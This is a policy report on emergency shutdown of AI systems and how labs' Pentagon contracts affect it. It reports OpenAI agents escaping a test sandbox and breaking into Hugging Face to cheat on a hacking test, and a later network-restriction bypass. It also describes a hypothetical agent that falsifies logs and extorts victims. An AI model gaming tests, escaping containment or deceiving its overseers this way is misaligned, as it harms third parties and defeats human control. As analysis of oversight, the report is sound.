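# Defense and intelligence work by AI labs and governments' ability to order an emergency shutdown

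## What it means for a government to halt an AI system

Frontier labs, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level of the day, also supply defense and intelligence agencies, and governments have come to treat their models as strategic assets. American examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. If one of their systems became dangerous, a government might want to stop it quickly. Whether it could, and whether the labs' defense work makes that easier or harder, depends first on what "stopping" means. The word covers several acts, and a government that can do one may be unable to do another.

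### One model, many copies

A model of this kind is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the weights bit by bit until the output improves. In a later stage of training, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the computers adjust the weights to favor whatever scored well. Inference means running a trained model to get output. Training and inference overlap in practice because reinforcement learning and testing both require running the model, often as an agent that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. A model can therefore affect other people's computers before any customer has used it.

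Training a frontier model requires a huge cluster of specialized chips for weeks or months, but running one copy takes far fewer. A lab with millions of users loads the same weights onto many separate groups of chips, some in its own data centers and some in those it rents from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Government customers may have more copies on networks closed to the public, including classified ones. Shutting down one copy therefore leaves the others running.

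Whether a government can halt a model therefore depends largely on who has the weights, since anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without the lab's help. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that it would be "a big deal" if labs had given the government their raw weights, because the government could then do much more than it can with access alone. Anthropic told the outlet that it does not share its weights. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and nobody knows how many copies of these open-weight models exist or where they are.

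### Five acts that go by the name of a halt

The mildest kind of halt is cutting off one user. The lab, or the cloud company that hosts the model, closes the user's account or blocks their network address, and other users notice no change.

A withdrawal takes a model off the market. Customers lose access to it, but the weights still exist and the lab's own researchers may keep using them.

An emergency shutdown means stopping a running system within seconds to days because it is causing serious harm or is about to. In its fullest form, it means stopping every copy, including those on machines the lab does not control.

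A pause is a temporary stop to training, testing or release, after which the lab intends to resume. It does not affect products already on sale.

Finally, a government can stop buying an AI system. A planned move off the system over weeks or months is a phase-out, and it protects at most the government as a customer. When the Pentagon dropped Anthropic's models in 2026, Anthropic kept selling them to others.

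Much of the political debate lumps these together as "kill switches". *AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses the term for any means of rapidly interrupting an AI system's operation or restricting what it does during a harmful incident. Such a switch can sit almost anywhere between the power supply and the software. It might block one network address or disconnect many, or cut off a single chip or a whole data center. Broader shutdowns stop more unrelated work. The person able to operate the switch may also have no connection to the company that made the model. An official with a shutdown order would first need to find out where the problem is coming from, which switch would end it with the least disruption, and whom to call.

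A case from June 2026 shows how much these acts can differ. The US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the ban did not cover. Its less powerful models stayed available. Digital Policy Alert, a database of government measures affecting the digital economy, dates the directive to June 12 and its end to June 30.

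The department thus got a complete withdrawal from a power to restrict one class of user, because of a gap in Anthropic's customer records. A lab that checked passports could have fully obeyed the same order and kept serving Americans. An order about access is also different from an order to stop training the next model. The June directive proves that a government can take a frontier model off the market in a day, at least when the lab hosts it and complies, but it is weak evidence about any of the other acts.

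### The breach of Hugging Face and OpenAI's two pauses

The question became urgent in July 2026. Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share models and datasets, reported on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The company said it did not know which model was behind the attack, which Fortune (2026) dates to July 9 to 13. Five days after Hugging Face's report, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it had never meant to release. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to give them no direct access to the internet. The models got out of that environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to look for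 them. OpenAI judged that all the evidence pointed to a narrow effort to cheat on the test.

The damage was modest. The agents reached a limited set of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several credentials that its services use. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, though it was still checking for effects on partners' and customers' data when it published its account. OpenAI later added that its models had also entered four accounts on four other services. The episode stood out because it was a loss of control, meaning that human oversight failed to constrain an autonomous AI system, and because it happened at one of the leading labs. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of agents had got out of the test environment and hundreds had joined the attack. OpenAI shut down one model, the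 prototype, by deactivating it, encrypting it and closing it to its researchers, but did not destroy the weights.

OpenAI then paused some of its own work. Immediately after the incident, it stopped all research-cluster jobs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, then restored them one by one. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Kahn dates that pause to late July, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) made it public on August 18. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that time.

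The second pause followed another escape on September 20, when an internal research model working on an information-search task found a gap in the network restrictions and sent queries to an outside public chatbot. OpenAI announced on September 25 that it had stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company planned to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), noted that ChatGPT and the company's public programming interface remained available to customers throughout. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report, confirms that training restarted on October 1 and reports that OpenAI had by then warned more than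 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

OpenAI made both decisions itself, about its own unreleased models on its own computers. That is about the easiest kind of halt, but parts of it still went wrong.

### What "able" consists of

A government can halt an AI system only if it knows of the danger, has the legal power to act, has the technical means, can withstand the loss of the system, and is willing to make the decision. Strength in one of these five does not make up for the lack of another. For example, a president with sweeping emergency powers cannot stop an incident that nobody has reported.

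A government can't respond to an AI incident until it knows about it, and even the lab may not know in time. OpenAI says its security team found the anomalous activity internally, and Kahn dates the discovery to July 20, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Reuters' sources, as quoted in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, said the lab did not know what had happened until Hugging Face had contained the attack. OpenAI itself acknowledges that Hugging Face was already working on containment when the two companies' teams got in touch. Governments can find out even later. In June an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, and the authorities heard of it only in September, according to TechSpot. Whatever legal powers Australia had over AI could not have helped during those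 three months.

Legal power means that an official may lawfully give the order and the company must obey. The June directive rested on export law, which lawmakers wrote to control who receives a technology. It is disputed whether American law gives the government broader power to halt a system. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown outright.

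The events of September 20 are a good test of technical means, because that time the lab did know. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but did not, and the run went on for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. That run was on OpenAI's own machines, and a copy on someone else's is harder to reach. To analyze the July break-in, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own infrastructure. An order to Z.ai would not have stopped that copy, because only Hugging Face, or somebody able to cut off its computers, could have done so.

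Hugging Face had turned to GLM-5.2 because the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests; their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. In effect, the company lost its suppliers during an emergency, and it managed because a substitute was available. It advised others to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines beforehand. The same holds for a ministry or an army, with much higher stakes. Shanahan expected the Pentagon to use frontier models for intelligence analysis and for drawing up operational plans. An organization is operationally dependent on a system when losing it before a replacement is ready would seriously harm the organization's work. OpenAI's pauses tell us little about this kind of harm. The company said they involved "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the lab bore the expense and its customers kept their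 products. When a government shuts down a model its own forces rely on, the harm is to those forces' operations.

A halt also depends on a government's willingness to order one, and in September the United States did not want to slow down. In the week of OpenAI's second pause, President Donald Trump agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information on the dangers of AI. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot" and meant to stay ahead (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). His remark does not settle what he would do in a real emergency, and his administration had restricted two Anthropic models in June. Still, OpenAI chose to pause at a time when the government had said it saw no need for a crackdown.

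### How the labs came into defense work

The leading labs took up military work within about two years. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defense agencies and their contractors, and Anthropic began offering its Claude models to intelligence and defense agencies through the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon's cloud. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025.

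The Pentagon became a large direct customer that summer, when its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made awards worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI for work on AI agents. When DefenseScoop asked whether the office had first vetted the companies' models for safe operational use, a defense official spoke generally about risk management and declined to elaborate. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the outlet that proper testing normally takes much longer than the Pentagon took to make the awards.

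In 2026 the Pentagon made agreements to run AI labs' models on its classified networks, including one with OpenAI in late February. By September it had stopped using models from Anthropic, one of its four suppliers in 2025, after a dispute that began in January over military uses and domestic surveillance.

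## Three views on how defense work affects the power to halt

Writers on AI policy hold three views on how the labs' defense work affects the government's power to shut AI down. Some think it gives officials the knowledge and authority they would need in an emergency. Others expect the government to become dependent on the systems it might have to stop, with nobody outside to warn of danger. A third group thinks the United States lacks the laws and mechanisms to shut down any AI system quickly, whoever the customer is. Most of these writers were addressing who should build the most powerful AI, how the Pentagon tests what it buys, or how electricity law works, rather than military shutdowns, so their conclusions about halts sometimes have to be inferred.

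### Defense ties make a halt easier

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for bringing the labs under the national security state. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be in charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He thought this could happen without literal nationalization. The labs might work with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, under defense contracts or in a joint venture with the big cloud companies.

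Aschenbrenner was mainly concerned with who would give the orders. He thought it reckless to leave such a weapon to a chief executive or a nonprofit board, and pointed out that the labs' special governance arrangements had collapsed the first time anyone tested them. A government has courts, a constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders, and these have held up for centuries. He wanted "a sane chain of command", with Congress as a check. This would help in an emergency because somebody would have the authority to stop the system, and the people below would be used to acting on orders at once.

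Two of his other reasons bear on a halt. The labs hired people without vetting them and could not keep out Chinese spies, whereas a government could screen the staff and guard the data centers. An American order cannot shut down stolen copies of a model's weights, so better security keeps a shutdown possible. Competing labs also find it hard to slow down alone, but a government in charge of all of them could use part of the country's lead for safety work without any one company losing ground to the others.

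Little of this has happened. Dubach found in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that, by May 2026, the labs had not merged and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it direct private industry, for any such project. Instead, a looser arrangement has developed, often called "soft nationalization", in which the labs stay private while the state's influence over them increases in steps. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a likely sequence. Officials first learn more through model tests and incident reports, then gain a say over some releases. Classified development work and military reliance on the models come later.

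A June 2026 executive order belongs near the start of that sequence because it invites labs to give the government 30 days with a new model before release. DW reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Samsung have voluntarily agreed to show new systems to the authorities first.

The Pentagon's contracts go further, giving officials people to contact at the labs if they hear that a model is misbehaving. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages the outlet obtained by suing the government. All four labs with 2025 awards agreed to brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, to join them in simulated crises, and to forecast the dangers of upcoming models. The stated purpose of the forecasts was "to avoid strategic surprise". Under OpenAI's February 2026 agreement,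 company engineers may also work alongside combatant commands. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, OpenAI says that safety researchers with security clearances will be "in the loop".

Officials already receive warnings through business ties of this kind. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the June order against Anthropic came after a partner of both the company and the government, reportedly Amazon, showed that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The warning alerted officials to the flaw but left open how to respond, since Anthropic considered the flaw minor and the government considered it grave.

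Other advocates of a larger state role differ on its form. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) lists both AI control and the chain of command among the issues a government project would have to address. The think tank IFP wants intelligence agencies to develop their own ways to monitor AI computing. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published on Schneier on Security, proposes a civilian approach in which the two companies would become national labs under democratic control if they failed financially.

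On this view, officials can halt a dangerous model only if they hear of the danger early, understand it, know whom to call and can give an order that people will obey. Defense work gives them early access, briefings, cleared staff and the bargaining power of a large customer. It also puts the model inside an organization that carries out urgent orders every day. Officials would use these advantages if a model became dangerous, so they are better able to stop one than officials without them.

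The weakest premise is that officials would use their power to halt AI work. The fear of China that would justify putting the national security state in charge of AI is also the strongest argument against pausing. Aschenbrenner imagined officials with ambiguous safety measurements wondering whether to delay the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He did not say what they should decide, and he admitted that he was not confident a government project would be competent.

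A government's bargaining power as a customer is also limited. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and considers it flexible but profoundly inadequate. A customer can set terms for what it buys, but the OpenAI prototype that helped break into Hugging Face was not for sale.

### Defense ties make a halt harder

A shutdown begins when someone concludes that a system is dangerous. Inside a defense program, the people best placed to reach that conclusion work for the agency that relies on the system or for the company that sells it, and neither has much reason to want it switched off. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute has been warning about this since the 2025 awards. She focuses on whether the models are fit for military use at all, but her concern also applies to shutdowns, because a government that cannot judge a model's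 fitness will not know when to stop it.

In comments that the AI Now Institute republished, Khlaaf said that independent assessment had always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. The Pentagon had recently halved the office that oversees the testing of new weapons. She thought the four labs' commercial models would probably fall short of the usual standard for critical military work. Their makers can also alter them in ways users do not expect. Grok, xAI's chatbot, praised Adolf Hitler in 2025 because xAI had changed the chatbot's standing instructions. Khlaaf worried that this kind of influence gives the labs, and possibly adversaries, far too much control over military systems.

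She also objects to the risk forecasts in the contracts, which people who favor closer ties consider useful. She told The Intercept that labs have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of their own products. She finds that their forecasts so far have included little evidence and have focused on risks that serve the companies' interests, such as an AI arms race.

The Pentagon has urged the companies to trust its own oversight, according to TechSpot. *OpenAI-DoW Deal* (Kara, 2026) describes the OpenAI agreement as a shift from safety guidelines that companies support to oversight within the state, with less outside intervention. The public cannot see what that oversight consists of. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment before handing over the document, and the papers released so far on Google's and xAI's deals have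 no such section.

Even a lab may not know what its model is doing. When Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Such secrecy matters for a shutdown because outsiders often notice trouble first. The public learned of the July break-in from Hugging Face, an independent company that was free to announce it. If an agent misbehaved on a classified network, the victims would probably be other users of that network, who could not disclose it publicly.

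Military users are likely to rely more on the models. BISI's *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic* describes a January 2026 Pentagon strategy that requires contracted models to be deployable within 30 days of public release and usable for "all lawful purposes". The Cairo Review predicts that if models become central to targeting, logistics or cyber operations, the state will demand assured access and the right to override the supplier. Assured access guarantees that nobody will cut the military off, which makes it close to the opposite of an off switch.

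Legislators have also tended to leave military systems out of their rules for AI. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not cover systems used exclusively for defense. A lab that officials call essential to beating China is further protected, because closing it starts to look like surrender. According to the Cairo Review article, some labs invite this when they argue for both strong safety rules and a decisive American lead. China then has grounds to treat them as part of a national security project, and both governments come under pressure to tie their labs more closely to the state.

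On this view, military users come to need a model. They and the supplier decide whether it is safe, while secrecy prevents anyone else from checking and exemptions keep ordinary regulators out. Users who need the model will not give it up, especially during a race with a rival, so the more defense agencies rely on it, the less likely a government is to stop it.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that people will not give up a system they need. At the start of 2026, BISI notes, Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the Pentagon still decided to drop it. This only partly undermines the claim, because the dispute was over terms of use rather than a dangerous malfunction, and US Central Command reportedly kept using Claude to identify targets in Iran after the ban. BISI expected the Pentagon to add suppliers to avoid depending on one, which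 would make any single model easier to give up. Extra suppliers would help much less if the danger came from something all the models shared.

The June export order supports both readings. The Cairo Review mentions reports that the National Security Agency was using Mythos at the time to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks, and the Commerce Department acted anyway. But the order concerned foreigners, not American agencies. Anthropic had also already fallen out with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. A lab on better terms with the Pentagon might have been treated more leniently.

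### The customer makes little difference

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), describes a hypothetical mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier lab's model and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on rented machines in a shared data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, creates new login credentials for itself and starts to extract payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The lab that made the model controls neither the agent nor the machines.

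This scenario doesn't involve a defense agency, and it is hard to see how one would help. Officials would have to find the building where the model is running and get someone there to stop the machines. The places where a model could run are more numerous, smaller and less visible than the labs' training clusters. If the companies involved would not act, Colgan and colleagues think officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

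Cutting the electricity is the last and least precise of the six responses examined. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) argues that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it quickly, because the people who wrote the rules for the power grid did not foresee having to disconnect an industrial site urgently because its computers were harming people thousands of miles away. By the time officials had obtained a court order and disconnected the site, the AI agent might have copied itself elsewhere.

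A military chain of command would not obviously do better than a company. The Brown paper describes several ways the gentler responses could fail: the developer may be unwilling or unable to act, the agent may have turned the company's own credentials and monitoring against it, or people may not agree soon enough that they have lost control. A capable system could itself cause any of these failures by persuading, deceiving or threatening whoever had the authority to switch it off, and there is no particular reason to think a general would be harder to fool with false logs than an executive.

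Feldgoise and colleagues approach the problem from an engineering perspective. Refineries and chemical plants have standard safety systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. With AI, different parties own the many possible switches, and which one to use depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking that person's access may be enough. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, several owners may have to carry out broader shutdowns together, and someone then has to verify that they worked. The people carrying out these steps don't need to know whether the model's developer has a Pentagon contract.

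Shutdown procedures are as incomplete as the equipment. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted, standard way to evaluate the security risks of frontier models and no proportionate remedies when it finds a problem, so it falls back on emergency export controls and closed-door pressure. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) consider it dangerously unclear who would operate the kill switches lawmakers want, what the switches would shut off, and when using them would be justified. Colgan and colleagues complain that the proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision.

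These writers hold that stopping an AI system quickly takes legal power, a workable procedure and physical means that act in time, and that the United States lacks these for every kind of AI system. A defense contract does not supply them. If so, whether the labs sell to the Pentagon makes little difference to the government's power to halt AI systems.

The legal premise is the weakest. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and withdrew both models worldwide within hours. Rozenshtein thinks the department most likely used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on a company immediately and without public comment. He finds the legal framework plausible on its face but thinks it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. An order that might not survive in court can still work if the company obeys. Colgan and colleagues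 also set aside the gravest cases, granting that people might quickly disregard legal and organizational obstacles in a civilizational emergency.

The customer may still matter, because the Brown paper is about why officials cannot count on a fast power cut and does not compare military customers with civilian ones. In a data center that the military itself runs, a commander needs no court order to switch off a machine. But Khlaaf's criticisms raise the question of whether anyone would tell the commander that it needed switching off.

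### Where the views part

People on different sides could agree on a lot. Someone can consistently believe both that nobody could catch an escaped agent in time and that a commander could shut down a military copy in minutes. The remaining disagreement is over six questions.

1. Who holds the switch for military copies? OpenAI says that it serves the Pentagon only through the cloud, that it runs its own safety stack (the filters and other safeguards around the model), and that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. If OpenAI can also cut off the service in practice, an order to the company would reach the military's copies. If the Pentagon obtains the override rights that The Cairo Review expects, the company may no longer be able to comply. A cloud provider might also be the one with its hand on the switch.

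2. Does dependence prevent withdrawal? Dropping a supplier over several months, with a replacement on the way, is much easier than losing a model overnight. Even the June withdrawal had a price: CEPA, a think tank, reports that an order meant to stop cyberattacks ended up hurting the people who defend against them. An army in the middle of a campaign could lose far more. Much depends on whether it has a tested substitute ready, and whether the substitute has the same fault.

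3. Can an agency judge a system that it uses itself? Its staff see how the model behaves in the field, as most outside reviewers cannot, but they also have missions to complete. Khlaaf wants independent assessment. So does Amodei, who argued in June 2026 that the government should be able to block models that third-party assessment shows to be unacceptably risky. The Pentagon asks for trust.

4. Does the legal power exist? The June order showed that officials can get a cooperative lab to withdraw a model, and the Brown paper denies that they can lawfully cut off a data center's electricity at speed. Both can be right. What remains open is whether any law reaches every copy of a model, military ones included, and would stand up in court. Rozenshtein thinks Congress will have to write a proper framework if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off.

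5. Could anyone carry out the order in time? President Trump sounds confident. He said in September that we "always have something to stop them", as Scribner reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Colgan and colleagues doubt it, at least once the developer has lost control. Military discipline can shorten the time between an order and the action. It does nothing to locate a copy that nobody knew about.

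6. Would a government act while a rival continues? The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. The objection quoted in the headline of Hale's report, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026), is that systems built in the United States would overwhelm the country anyway. CEPA says that Chinese competitors gained ground while Washington restricted Anthropic's models. IFP hopes that a longer American lead would give the government more time and leverage to manage the risks of AI that automates AI research. That only helps if the government is willing to give up some of the lead when the time comes.

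## Who can switch off a model running on military networks

Once a copy of Anthropic's Claude was running on the Pentagon's classified networks, Anthropic could not turn it off, change it or see what it was doing. This is the case with the best public evidence. OpenAI describes a different arrangement, in which it keeps control of its models' safeguards. The public knows little about the other suppliers beyond a few leaked clauses.

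### The contracts

In July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), gave four labs awards of up to $200 million each for prototypes. Anthropic's and OpenAI's awards run for two years. According to Biometric Update's *Pentagon invests $1 billion in commercial AI for national security missions* (2025), each company first identifies and tests possible military uses for its models, and whether later phases go ahead depends on the results.

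At least two of the awards, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, are Other Transaction agreements, a kind of contract outside the government's main procurement rules. Poulson, who writes a newsletter that covers military AI contracts, points out that agencies do not have to list these agreements on USASpending.gov, the public database of federal spending. Most of what outsiders know about the terms comes from company statements, leaks and lawsuits.

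OpenAI's agreement for classified networks dates from February 27, 2026. A document obtained by The Intercept suggests that it amended the 2025 award. The clauses that OpenAI published the next day allow the military to use its models "for all lawful purposes". This is a lawful-use clause, meaning that the law sets the limits regardless of the supplier's own policy. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, the two sides added terms on March 2 that forbid intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using commercially acquired personal data. None of the published clauses covers what happens if a model malfunctions.

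xAI also made a deal for classified work in February, and Google followed in April. Then, on May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, which handle secret and top-secret data. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* lists them as SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It was unclear which of them already had permission to run anything on those networks.

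In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the Pentagon had disclosed nothing of substance about these contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text and asked whether all eight companies had agreed to the same terms. She also urged seven of the companies to publish their contracts themselves (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

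Deals with intelligence agencies are even harder to trace. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that national security agencies relied on Claude for "mission-critical" work such as intelligence analysis, but he gave no prices or terms. OpenAI's March revision excludes the National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies, which would need a new agreement. Poulson found a separate OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks.

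### How Claude reached the classified networks

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contains the fullest public account of how a frontier model gets onto military systems. The court was ruling on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier on national security grounds. The court's account rests on evidence that Anthropic submitted and the government did not dispute.

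Anthropic trains a version of Claude for national security users, called Claude Gov, and hands it to the Pentagon or to a main contractor such as Palantir, which deployed Claude through its Maven Smart System. The Pentagon and the cloud company that hosts the model then run their own security tests. They also test the model on prompts that resemble real work, comparing its behavior with set baselines and human answers. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this testing, though it responds to feedback and requests. Once the model passes, the Pentagon approves it for operations.

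From then on, the copy's weights stay the same until somebody replaces the whole model. Anthropic can't read the prompts that military users enter. A monitoring program scores those prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the program can't block anything. In the commercial version of Claude, by contrast, safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

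Anthropic cannot install an update without the approval of the government and its cloud provider, Amazon Web Services, according to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), a WIRED article that AI News republished. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous flaw in Claude Gov, it could warn the Pentagon and offer a new model, but the old one would keep running until the customer acted.

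In March 2026, Pentagon Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might try to disable Claude, or alter its behavior, during a military operation. Anthropic replied in an appeals court filing that it had no kill switch for deployed models, as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported. The company had an interest in saying so, since the designation threatened its business. But the government had access to the systems and offered no evidence of a back door, and by August the government had backed away from the claim.

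An earlier account by the blogger thezvi (2026) describes Anthropic as having more control. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, which draws on public and private sources, reports that Claude Gov had outside monitoring programs that could refuse requests, and that Anthropic engineers could watch queries. The court's version is better evidence because both sides had the chance to contest it.

An order to Anthropic alone therefore could not have stopped Claude Gov. The order would have had to go to the Pentagon or the company running the servers.

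It is less clear who holds the weights. The machines that run the model need a copy, so the files must be somewhere inside the classified system. Yet Anthropic has said that it does not share its weights with the government. Both can be true if the cloud company stores the files and officials can only send prompts through an interface. In that case, the person who would switch the model off may be a cloud company employee with a security clearance, acting on the Pentagon's instructions.

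### Vendor-run services and isolated copies

OpenAI claims much more control than Anthropic had. It says it runs and updates the classifiers that check what goes into and comes out of the models on its Pentagon service. It also says it can independently verify that the military stays within the agreed limits. If that is true, OpenAI can learn something about how the military uses its models and can block some requests.

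OpenAI's cloud-only policy also rules out "edge" devices, meaning computers in the field or on board a weapon. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) correctly notes that cloud systems are easier to cut off if something goes wrong. However, cloud hosting, which Claude also used, does not determine who would cut off the model.

A lab can normally withdraw a model from a rented data center over the internet, as Anthropic did within hours in June, but classified clouds have no connection to the public internet. To stop a model there, OpenAI would probably need cleared staff inside the system with the credentials to shut down the service. The February amendment assigns the company's engineers to help government employees set up and use the system, but no published clause gives them authority to turn it off.

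If the lab runs the model as a service, officials can have that one company withdraw a faulty model from military and civilian customers at the same time. The lab may also notice a fault in one customer's system that threatens the others. But a private company could also cut off an army during an operation. An isolated copy on a military network removes that risk, and a commander can stop it without asking anyone outside. But it keeps running after the lab has withdrawn the same model everywhere else, and the people in charge of it may not know why the lab withdrew the model.

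The Pentagon seems to be moving toward copies of models that it controls. Michael told CNBC in May that its new suppliers included providers of open-source models. The military can hold the weights of those models itself, so the developer cannot switch them off. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department was also deploying frontier models tuned for military use. An emergency order that named only the commercial version of a model might not cover the tuned version, even if both had the same fault.

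### Clauses that could help or hinder a halt

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo gave the Pentagon 180 days to put a lawful-use clause into every contract for AI services. Such a clause covers what the military may do with a working model and does not appear to address shutting down a broken one, but it could conflict with restrictions a supplier imposes for safety reasons. Suppose OpenAI found that its model behaved erratically when planning cyber operations and set its classifiers to block such requests. The military could object that cyber operations are lawful. Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, finds that the published text does not make clear whether the lawful-use clause or OpenAI's control over its safeguards would prevail.

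In his memo, Hegseth calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks these constraints can reasonably include technical safeguards as well as written policies. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon went further and asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates".

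OpenAI says it rejected that wording and that the document was a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Another document both parties signed on February 6 indicates that OpenAI had accepted a contract version with the same number. The public record doesn't show which account is right, but OpenAI's explanation confirms that the Pentagon proposed the clause.

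Google appears to have conceded more than OpenAI. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI has "full discretion" over its safeguards, while Google agreed to adjust safety settings when the government asks. Google's contract gives it no right "to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*.

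Of the terms that have become public, this one comes closest to banning a supplier from disabling a system in use. It falls short of a ban because withdrawing a model that has started to malfunction is different from vetoing a military decision. During an operation, however, the two might have the same effect on the commander, and a cautious company lawyer would hesitate to approve a withdrawal.

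OpenAI's right to end its contract if the government breaks the terms is also poorly suited to an emergency shutdown. It covers misuse by the government but does not clearly cover danger from the model itself. Tillipman adds that termination comes too late to prevent the use that provoked it. Under ordinary procurement rules, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterwards. Under an Other Transaction agreement, the supplier has only the exit rights it negotiated.

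Even a lab with a clear right to withdraw its model might not be able to do so. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to rely on Claude so heavily that, if Anthropic told them to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

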